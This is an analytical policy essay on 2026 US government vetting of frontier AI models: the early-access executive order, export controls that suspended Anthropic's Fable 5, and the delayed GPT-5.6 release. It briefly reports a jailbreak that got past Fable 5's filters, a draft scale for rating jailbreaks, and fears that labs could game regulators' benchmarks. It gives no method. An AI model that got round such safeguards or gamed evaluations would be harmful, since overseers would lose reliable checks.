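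The second step gives the government up to 30 days of access before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than its public release. Press summaries often described it as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so an ordinary customer could wait well over a month even if the government never exceeded its 30 days.

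In April, Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members itself. Under the third step, officials would help choose partners, but the order contains no criteria for selecting them and no appeal for a company left out. Chilson's worry about insiders applies even if everyone participates willingly. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the related argument that limited releases may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while distracting from ordinary patching.

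For up to 30 days, the government might also be the only outsider with access to a model. The order leaves the rules for how agencies may use the model to later agreements, and does not provide for access by Congress or the courts. Some commentators objected that early access for an intelligence agency is not a safety review. Tech Policy Press argued in May that such a model has become part of one country's intelligence apparatus before anyone else can use it. The NSA could both find dangers for the developer to fix and learn to use the model for espionage, but Section 3 does not require it to report the dangers to the public.

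### From 90 days to 30

The final order did shorten the period of government access, as reported. Politico had published the May draft, and a passage quoted by PPC Land (2026) allows access for up to 90 days before release to trusted partners. Lennett (2026) compared the two versions in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* and found the same change. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. The only other notable difference BGR found is that the final order adds the Secretary of Commerce to those consulted, alongside the head of the department's standards agency.

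The cut from 90 days to 30 lowered the maximum from a third of a nine-month lead to a ninth, which matters to a company deciding whether to take part. But the scheme is voluntary, so the cut did not change the government's legal powers. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut a minor win for the industry and said that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

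Sacks praised the signed order, and NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports his assurance that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system. The order's wording is weaker. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but they can still use their powers under other laws, which Section 5 preserves. Ten days later Commerce cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without needing the order, apparently under export control law.

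The disclaimer also does not cover an informal request like the one in April, which was never formally mandatory. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer who believed the voluntary scheme had become compulsory would have to sue under some other law.

The May draft contained the same disclaimer, but it evidently did not reassure Sacks, who still warned Trump about de facto licensing. By June he used it as his main evidence that the order was harmless, although the shorter period of access did not strengthen the disclaimer.

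Others objected to the order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought that its "voluntarism" was a fiction and that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI, perhaps including what models may say. Sanders is right that the text makes participation voluntary, since it sets no penalty for developers that refuse. Thierer's claim that participation is not voluntary in practice is most plausible for companies that want federal contracts, and TechTarget doubted that review would be optional for them.

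## The export-control order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block requests for help with hacking. Within three days, Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), and the government had learned of it.

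Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it did not, according to an Axios report cited by Transformer. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that evening that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute and got its last reply at 9:57 p.m., about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

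Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes some sense because officials had approved each organisation that could use Mythos 5, whereas anybody could buy Fable 5.

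On 30 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, to say that neither model needed a licence any longer. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the letter. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

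Anthropic had made concessions to get Fable 5 back online. It trained a new filter that, by its own figures, stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It promised the government more access to important models before release, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a share of its computing power. Some of this continued work Anthropic had been doing with federal testers for almost two years. No law required any of it, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse while its newest products were off the market.

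### How a nationality rule became a licence for everyone

Export controls cover physical goods, software and technical information that could help a foreign adversary. A company that wants to send a controlled item to certain countries or customers must first get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rules also cover some transfers that never cross a border. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian colleague in the same office, the law treats the disclosure as an export to Brazil, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. This rule on "deemed exports" does not apply to disclosures to American citizens or permanent residents.

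According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic could have roughly complied with the first part by blocking foreign internet addresses, since an address usually shows where a user is. But an address does not show citizenship. Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Canadian student in Boston from her American flatmate, or one colleague from another on a shared company account.

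To keep Fable 5 online, Anthropic would have had to check a passport or residence permit for every user, and the order took effect immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concludes that the order spared American citizens in theory but was close to a blanket ban in practice. Transformer argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everybody and chose export law knowing that Anthropic would have to withdraw the model. Officials had earlier asked the company to pause the release, which supports that reading.

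Whatever the intention, Commerce had in effect imposed a licence requirement on a product that Americans were using at home. Export law made this easy because BIS can impose such a requirement by private letter, with fewer checks than a licence application goes through. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed Lutnick's letter and that no such review was necessary.

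Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the review process in the June executive order. The order disclaims mandatory licensing and sets no penalty for skipping the review, but export controls now supply one, so a developer that has heard Kessler's answer would be rash to treat the review as optional.

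### Whether the order was lawful

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine the two provisions it cites. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

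In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for such a risk, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country. A rule about Russian and Chinese military intelligence does not obviously apply to civilians in other countries, such as Canada.

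A more basic dispute is whether using a model amounts to exporting it. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website and that companies rely on them. The House's attempt to extend export law to remote access also suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

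The government would probably reply that access gives away part of the technology if a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to older software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. By that logic, access to a model should not count as an export just because someone could laboriously copy its abilities.

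Rozenshtein, who called the government's authority plausible, offers a different theory. In export law, "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon might qualify. His theory would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters failed to block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. Lutnick's letter also named the models rather than their answers.

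The legal case for the order was stronger for Anthropic's foreign researchers, at least those who handle the weights directly. But on 26 June Lutnick exempted the company's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction, so the longest-lasting controls applied mainly to ordinary customers, for whom the legal case was weakest.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked about procedure in a letter to the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They pointed out that the 2018 Act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether the department had complied. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the restriction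 lifted.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The 2018 Act also exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. If courts never decide whether Commerce had this authority, it can send the same kind of letter to another developer.

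### A narrow flaw and a large response

David Sacks gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyberweapon usable, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company put its consumer product ahead of safety. Transformer, citing Axios, reports a different reason from an unnamed official: Fable 5 had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Better safeguards on the model would address Sacks's concern but would not strengthen those systems.

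Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It said that the evidence showed only minor findings, that other public models could match them without any bypass, and that such a flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that if regulators applied the same standard to every developer, none could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that never fail.

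After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the findings. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but independent security experts agreed with it.

This reply doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos-level hacking ability was too dangerous for general sale. Fable 5's filters were the main thing preventing customers from using that ability. Anthropic also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would allow a wide range of forbidden uses. An official could reasonably treat a small failure as a warning of a larger one. But that reasoning doesn't justify singling out Fable 5 among models with similar weaknesses, and it supports closer monitoring at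 least as well as a shutdown.

Many cybersecurity professionals opposed the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that had more than 40 signatures by Sunday 14 June, including those of executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). By Tuesday it had close to 150 (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). The signatories argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", since attackers could get similar help elsewhere. Stamos added that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete automated attack, and those had never been sold to the public.

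AI Village, which helped draft the letter, runs public events where people try to break AI safeguards. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that states may regulate AI companies and that determined attackers can get past any model's guardrails, but objects that a policy requiring perfect guardrails would be impossible to apply consistently. It also points out that many of the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software are not American citizens, so a rule based on nationality shuts out people whose repairs protect American computers.

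*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, gives mixed evidence on how much 18 days without the models hurt defenders. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of the browser. Across all open-source software, though, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws by late May and maintainers had patched 97. If repairs are the bottleneck, a short break in finding new flaws does less damage than the open letter implies. The loss is greater for teams that also use the models to write the repairs.

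Critics also suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to do so. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Kessler denied that a complaint had driven the decision, telling the House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government assesses frontier models independently. He said CAISI does this work. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

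Both statements can be true only if the decision rested on something other than the strength of the safeguards, or if senior officials weighed CAISI's findings differently. Krikorian writes that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing while the order was in force, which makes it hard for outsiders to check either explanation.

Other evidence suggests that the order was not purely a vendetta. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, and by then it had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Officials may have been alarmed and also more willing to act against a company they disliked. A published standard would have helped to separate the two motives, because anyone could have compared Anthropic's treatment with it.

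### The powers Anthropic had asked for

Days before the order, Anthropic had asked Congress to let the government stop dangerous releases, an irony that some of its critics enjoyed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of the example figure in the 2023 licensing paper, but only if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The proposal addresses the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that would make the other three worse. Each developer would publish its test results and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to review them. The government could then block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to worldwide revenue.

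Anthropic's full proposal pairs the agency's authority to write rules with "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against excessive discretion. In the essay he published alongside it, Amodei conceded that regulators often lack the information to decide well, a point accelerationists take from Hayek. Independent testing would partly address that problem by giving officials evidence that neither they nor the developer had produced.

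The June order had almost none of the elements in this proposal. Congress had not passed a statute on releasing AI models, so Commerce stretched an export law. Nobody had published a threshold for judging Fable 5. The government had helped test the model's safeguards for weeks before the launch, but no rule tied consequences to the results. The written order gave Anthropic no time to fix the flaw, although the two sides dispute what officials had offered beforehand.

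Other critics identified similar gaps. Krikorian wanted a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the safety group that had welcomed vetting in May, still held that Washington must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations. But its president, Brad Carson, said that this decision did not meet the standard of a consistent process free of favouritism, MeriTalk reported. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) also criticised the lack of proportionate remedies. An agency with a choice of remedies could have ordered a repair by a fixed date, or suspended one function, before removing the whole product.

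Anthropic was therefore consistent in asking for a blocking power and opposing this use of one. Someone can support search warrants and still object when police enter a house without one. Anthropic's position would look worse if it had rejected an adverse decision made under rules like those it proposed, but it has not yet faced such a decision.

Its proposed safeguards would also need to work in an emergency. If attackers were already using a model against hospitals, an agency could not wait for a full hearing. American courts handle a similar problem with temporary restraining orders. A judge may issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Lutnick's restriction had no set end date and applied "until further notice".

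The threshold is harder to write than the procedure. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker would still need
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

By Anthropic's account, the June report would have scored low on the first criterion. A shared scale would let officials explain why one flaw called for a shutdown and another for a repair. It would also have the weakness that worried Andreessen, because the largest developers and their cloud partners would write the standard for judging their own products.

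Accelerationists can reply that officials with discretion will always end up using it this way, whatever the statute requires. The June order is good evidence for this. The 2018 Act already required consultation and notice, but Commerce acted without either. Only ten days earlier, the executive order had disclaimed compulsory licensing. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) treats the export-control order as a sign that the administration is newly willing to control the industry, so even officials who had promised light regulation used the power once they were frightened. A new licensing law would not by itself stop BIS from sending another letter. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only lawful way to block a release and let judges examine the evidence.

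The word "always" is too strong, however. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, which lets officials demand documents and test general-purpose models under published legal powers. Officials could still misuse those powers, but companies can read them in advance. In June, as in April, American officials restricted a model even though there was no licensing law. The libertarian Cato Institute concluded that Congress should pass a framework to constrain officials. Opponents of licensing would want that law to remove powers that safety advocates would rather define and keep, but both groups need legislation.

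### Exclusion by nationality and the reaction abroad

Citizenship is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Read literally, the order let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while it barred a British hospital's security team. It makes more sense as a measure against foreign states. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, interpreted it that way in *Dependence Day?* (2026), arguing that Washington was extending its technological containment strategy from chips to models, partly to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling them. But a foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or set up a company in Delaware, so a nationality rule mostly stops people who follow the law.

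When Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, access depended on the user's organisation rather than nationality, which still left foreign organisations at a disadvantage. The first approvals went to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and the exemption covered their foreign employees. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model again, but a French bank could not. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners in the United States and abroad when the controls ended. Four weeks earlier, on 2 June, it had announced wider access to Mythos for organisations in more than 15 countries.

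European leaders had an early chance to object at the G7 summit in Evian, where Emmanuel Macron met Amodei. RUSI reports that the leaders did not discuss the directive and that the meeting settled nothing, although news emerged there that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to assess flaws in models. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The dispute remained a negotiation between Washington and Anthropic, even though citizens of other countries had lost access overnight.

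The French council described the shutdown as the arrival of a "kill switch" that Europeans had worried about for months. It cited earlier cases, including Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 under American sanctions. It wants European governments to favour European suppliers, reserve computing power for European models, and recruit foreign researchers put off by American restrictions. The council regards talk of catastrophic AI risk as a long-standing strategy by large technology companies to keep the best systems for themselves, a view close to Andreessen's account of Bootleggers.

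Competitors saw the order as a commercial opening. According to Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir encouraged customers to rely on models they could run themselves. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a sovereign frontier model. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) concluded that the order had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. These announcements show what companies thought would appeal to customers, but not yet that many customers left. Several of the European projects were also under way before June.

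Leicht predicted much of this in *Cut Off*, a month before the order. He expected security fears, scarce computing power and American strategic interests to make access to the best models selective, and he thought Washington would eventually use access as leverage in unrelated disputes. He agrees with accelerationists that restricting start-ups and ambitious users harms innovation, but he blames the restrictions more on the technology's dangers and the market than on Anthropic's lobbying.

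Leicht suggests that allied countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for contractual guarantees of access. If the American government forced the companies to break the contract, they would lose power for expensive data centres and have a strong reason to lobby against the restriction. The French council doubts that hosting the computers is enough, because a company under American orders can shut off a service wherever its servers are. Leicht's arrangement might deter a long exclusion, but it would have done little to help a user in Paris on the night of 12 June.

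## The delayed release of GPT-5.6 and the vetting framework

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to federal officials before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer. On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told his staff the same day that the first release would be a limited preview, The Information reported.

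The White House's offices for cybersecurity and for science policy made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. Anthropic had set its own limits on Mythos, and the White House objected in April only after the company wanted to relax them.

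An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The test results in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly support this. Sol, the strongest of the three versions, roughly matched Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark while generating about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

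The restriction also covered the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as its previous model, GPT-5.5, so holding it back would have made little difference unless it was much better at hacking than its general ability suggested. OpenAI reported strong gains in hacking ability for all three versions, which partly supports the officials' position.

### Access for about 20 companies

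OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that OpenAI did not name them. Its announcement said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. In a blunter memo to staff, which Quartz (2026) also covered, Altman said officials were approving access customer by customer.

According to OpenAI's account, reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company sent names to the government and the government gave feedback. OpenAI therefore drew up the list, and officials could object to names on it. The government would never have considered a hospital that OpenAI left out. If officials had rejected a hospital on the list, it would have had no published criteria to argue from and nobody to appeal to.

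OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from customers, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI accepted the limit as the surest route to a general release within weeks.

CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI had also spoken of a green light from the government's leaders, according to Fortune (2026). Altman told CNBC that his talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott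 Bessent were a "collaborative back and forth" and that OpenAI had made many changes during them. OpenAI made the model generally available on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The White House official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait. Altman said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but it waited. The official's denial also protects the government, because a company can hardly appeal against a refusal that the government says it never made.

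Officials stayed involved after the release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report of 17 July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government's approval for the partner lists of their security programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. The government apparently handled these approvals through a programme called Gold Eagle. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House again called participation voluntary. If the report is right, officials had turned their one-off objection in April into a routine.

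### Accelerationists and investors after the request

Since 12 June, people had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the request to OpenAI that it was not. The request also made the government's conduct harder for accelerationists to excuse, since they could no longer attribute it to one company's quarrel with Washington.

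David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, reminded his followers on X that Trump had declared a global AI race a year earlier and had chosen to win it by being "pro-innovation". "President Trump was exactly right," he wrote, warning against deviating from that strategy. The wording let him attack the policy without attacking the president. His argument rests on the race with China rather than on an objection to state power, so it would be much weaker if officials could show that an open release helped China more than a delay did.

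Guillaume Verdon's stated principles allow fewer exceptions. They include a separation of AI and state, which rules out the government's customer list even if the list helps the United States win.

Marc Andreessen repeated his 2023 argument in mid-June. He warned of a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies and said the market should decide which of them succeed, according to Decrypt's *Marc Andreessen Warns Against 'Government-Protected Cartel' of Major AI Firms*. That month he also wrote a long satirical post on X, which Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, summarised at second hand. Half of the post portrays regulators as choking garage start-ups and jokes that they would once have banned the horse-drawn carriage. The other half parodies the case for regulation by exaggerating it. The post shows that he still distrusts regulators, but not what he thought officials should do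 about GPT-5.6.

The posts are evidence against Techdirt's claim on 29 June that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had met the restrictions with "crickets". Techdirt's narrower complaint, that neither man had shown any public regret for backing Trump, still stands. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* was just as scornful, and applied the accelerationist movement's own insult, "decel", to the president its allies had helped to elect.

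The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the news was "hugely bearish" and would lead to "re-rating pressure", meaning that investors would pay less for each dollar an AI company earns. Such pressure could come from lost revenue. If a new model leads the market for nine months, as Leicht's estimate suggests, and earns its extra revenue evenly over that time, a 13-day delay costs about 5% of that revenue. A one-in-ten chance that officials hold the model back until rivals catch up, which would eliminate the extra revenue, costs about 10% on average. The lack of any published limit on delays probably worried investors more than the 13 days did, because they can plan for a short, fixed delay.

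Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, thought the request was one of the biggest changes in AI in four years. He argued that competing laboratories had driven progress by constantly overtaking each other. Delaying one company weakens that pressure only if the others expect to be delayed too, and after GPT-5.6 they had reason to. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, feared that the request would hurt investment and the spread of AI through the wider economy. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that this was how to "crash the U.S. AI market".

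Some people in the industry supported the government's involvement. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" thought it better for the government to intervene early than late. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, called its involvement "super important", provided it balanced safety with broad access. There is a good argument for intervening early. Officials who practise on a model that cannot yet carry out a full attack can make mistakes without doing much harm. If they first act after a disaster, they will be frightened and in a hurry. But practice helps only if it produces a procedure that later officials can follow.

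### The quarrel over blame

When the White House blocked the wider release of Mythos in the spring, Shakeel Hashim of Transformer said, "This is what happens in the absence of actual regulation." He argued that officials had to improvise because legislators had left them no rules to apply.

Techdirt blames the investors who backed Trump in 2024. It argues that he has since imposed a worse version of what they accused Joe Biden of planning, and that they mind less than they should because they mainly wanted access to the president. Its evidence for this motive is an interview in which the investor Jason Calacanis explained why his peers preferred Trump: "Because Biden didn't return their calls." Calacanis said he was describing Silicon Valley rather than his own beliefs. His account is useful evidence about one circle of investors, but it cannot establish what Andreessen or Horowitz wanted.

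In 2024, Horowitz argued that governments should wait to regulate AI until something happened that needed regulating. He compared acting earlier to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that goes 500 miles an hour. By that standard, he could accept some control of Mythos in 2026 without contradicting himself. But a government that waits for evidence of danger will have no procedure ready when the evidence comes, which is what Hashim complains about.

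Others blame the companies that raised the alarm. In September, Sacks described the panic over AI as a political ploy by major players, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). He suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had renewed calls for reform. Applied to the events of June, the theory would be that Anthropic frightened officials by advertising Mythos as too dangerous to sell. A deliberate plot is unlikely because the first restrictions hit Anthropic itself, but the company may have brought them about unintentionally.

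OpenAI had not presented the comparably capable GPT-5.5 as too dangerous to sell, and the government treated it more leniently, which fits the theory that Anthropic's warnings mattered. GPT-5.6 is evidence against that theory, because the government restricted it even though OpenAI said it expected the model to benefit defenders and placed it below its highest risk level. By June, however, officials were comparing new models with Mythos, so Anthropic's warnings may still have shaped the standard they applied to OpenAI.

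Internal government records could help show whether the models' abilities or Anthropic's warnings led to the restrictions. If officials acted in April and June on tests by CAISI or the National Security Agency, the models' abilities would explain the restrictions, whatever Anthropic had said. If the records are mostly Anthropic's announcements and calls from worried executives, the warnings would deserve more of the blame.

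Hashim's claim needs different evidence, showing that officials looked for a lawful procedure and found none. The record so far tends to weaken his claim. Commerce apparently skipped procedures in the 2018 export-control law, so it might have ignored a licensing statute too. Also, most of the rules that accelerationist allies fought were state bills, which could not have governed how the department treated Fable 5.

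A federal example supports Hashim's argument better. On its first day in office, the Trump administration rescinded Biden's requirement that developers report their safety tests to the government. That rule did not let officials stop a release, but it would have given them regular test results and some practice in reading them before Mythos appeared. The two explanations are compatible. Fear of Mythos, well founded or not, can explain why the government intervened, and the lack of a federal statute can explain the form the intervention took.

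### A framework without a public text

Trump's June order gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified tests and the voluntary scheme for early access. A few days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that companies still did not know the exact review process, what counted as a frontier model, or whether the scheme was really voluntary. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework. It did not release the document, the tests' metrics or the date companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

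The framework's outline is known from the order and press reports. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests measure hacking ability. The government scores a submitted model against classified benchmarks and shares it with federal agencies and trusted companies. Techdirt, citing Axios, says the framework reportedly excludes open models. Techdirt counts the 30 days of early access back from public release, while the order counts them back from the release to trusted partners. Only the framework's unpublished text could settle which applies.

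The framework's scope is uncertain for the same reason. The order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes covered models much more broadly, as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Outsiders cannot check which description officials apply.

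CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had still not released the framework's text. Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's critique, found on 13 October that it was still unreleased. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute tests American models before release.

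Part of the secrecy comes from the order, which required a classified testing process. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, had also warned in June that laboratories might "game" any benchmark that regulators relied on. These are reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the passing score, but not the timetable, the rules for choosing trusted partners or the steps open to a company that disagrees with a result.

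Secrecy also favours the largest developers, which help to shape the process and talk to officials regularly, while start-ups, safety groups and independent researchers have to rely on the press. Some critics repeated in Techdirt the long-standing accelerationist argument that formal licensing would favour big companies. A secret scheme may favour them even more, because a small company can at least hire a lawyer to read a published rule.

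### Whether the scheme amounts to licensing

Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but he argues that together the steps amount to one, because the president now in effect sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public may have it. In his view, the voluntary framework was no longer truly voluntary after the order against Anthropic, because every developer could see what might follow a refusal. He suspects that OpenAI had learned from that order when it agreed to delay GPT-5.6.

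Dean Ball reached a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the June order "de facto involuntary" and predicted that officials would refuse every release until they had a safety standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, since GPT-5.6 went on sale more than three weeks before the White House finished its framework. Officials could be satisfied without a standard, although outsiders don't know what satisfied them.

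The best test of whether the scheme is voluntary would be what happens to a developer that refuses. Anthropic reportedly declined to pause Fable 5, and Commerce shut the model down within days. Techdirt mentioned reports in June that the administration was furious with Meta for being the only leading American developer that would not let officials vet its models in advance. It did not report any penalty. Conner's case would be much weaker if Meta released a model as capable as Mythos without a review and faced no consequences, but until a developer tries that, companies have only Anthropic's example to go by.

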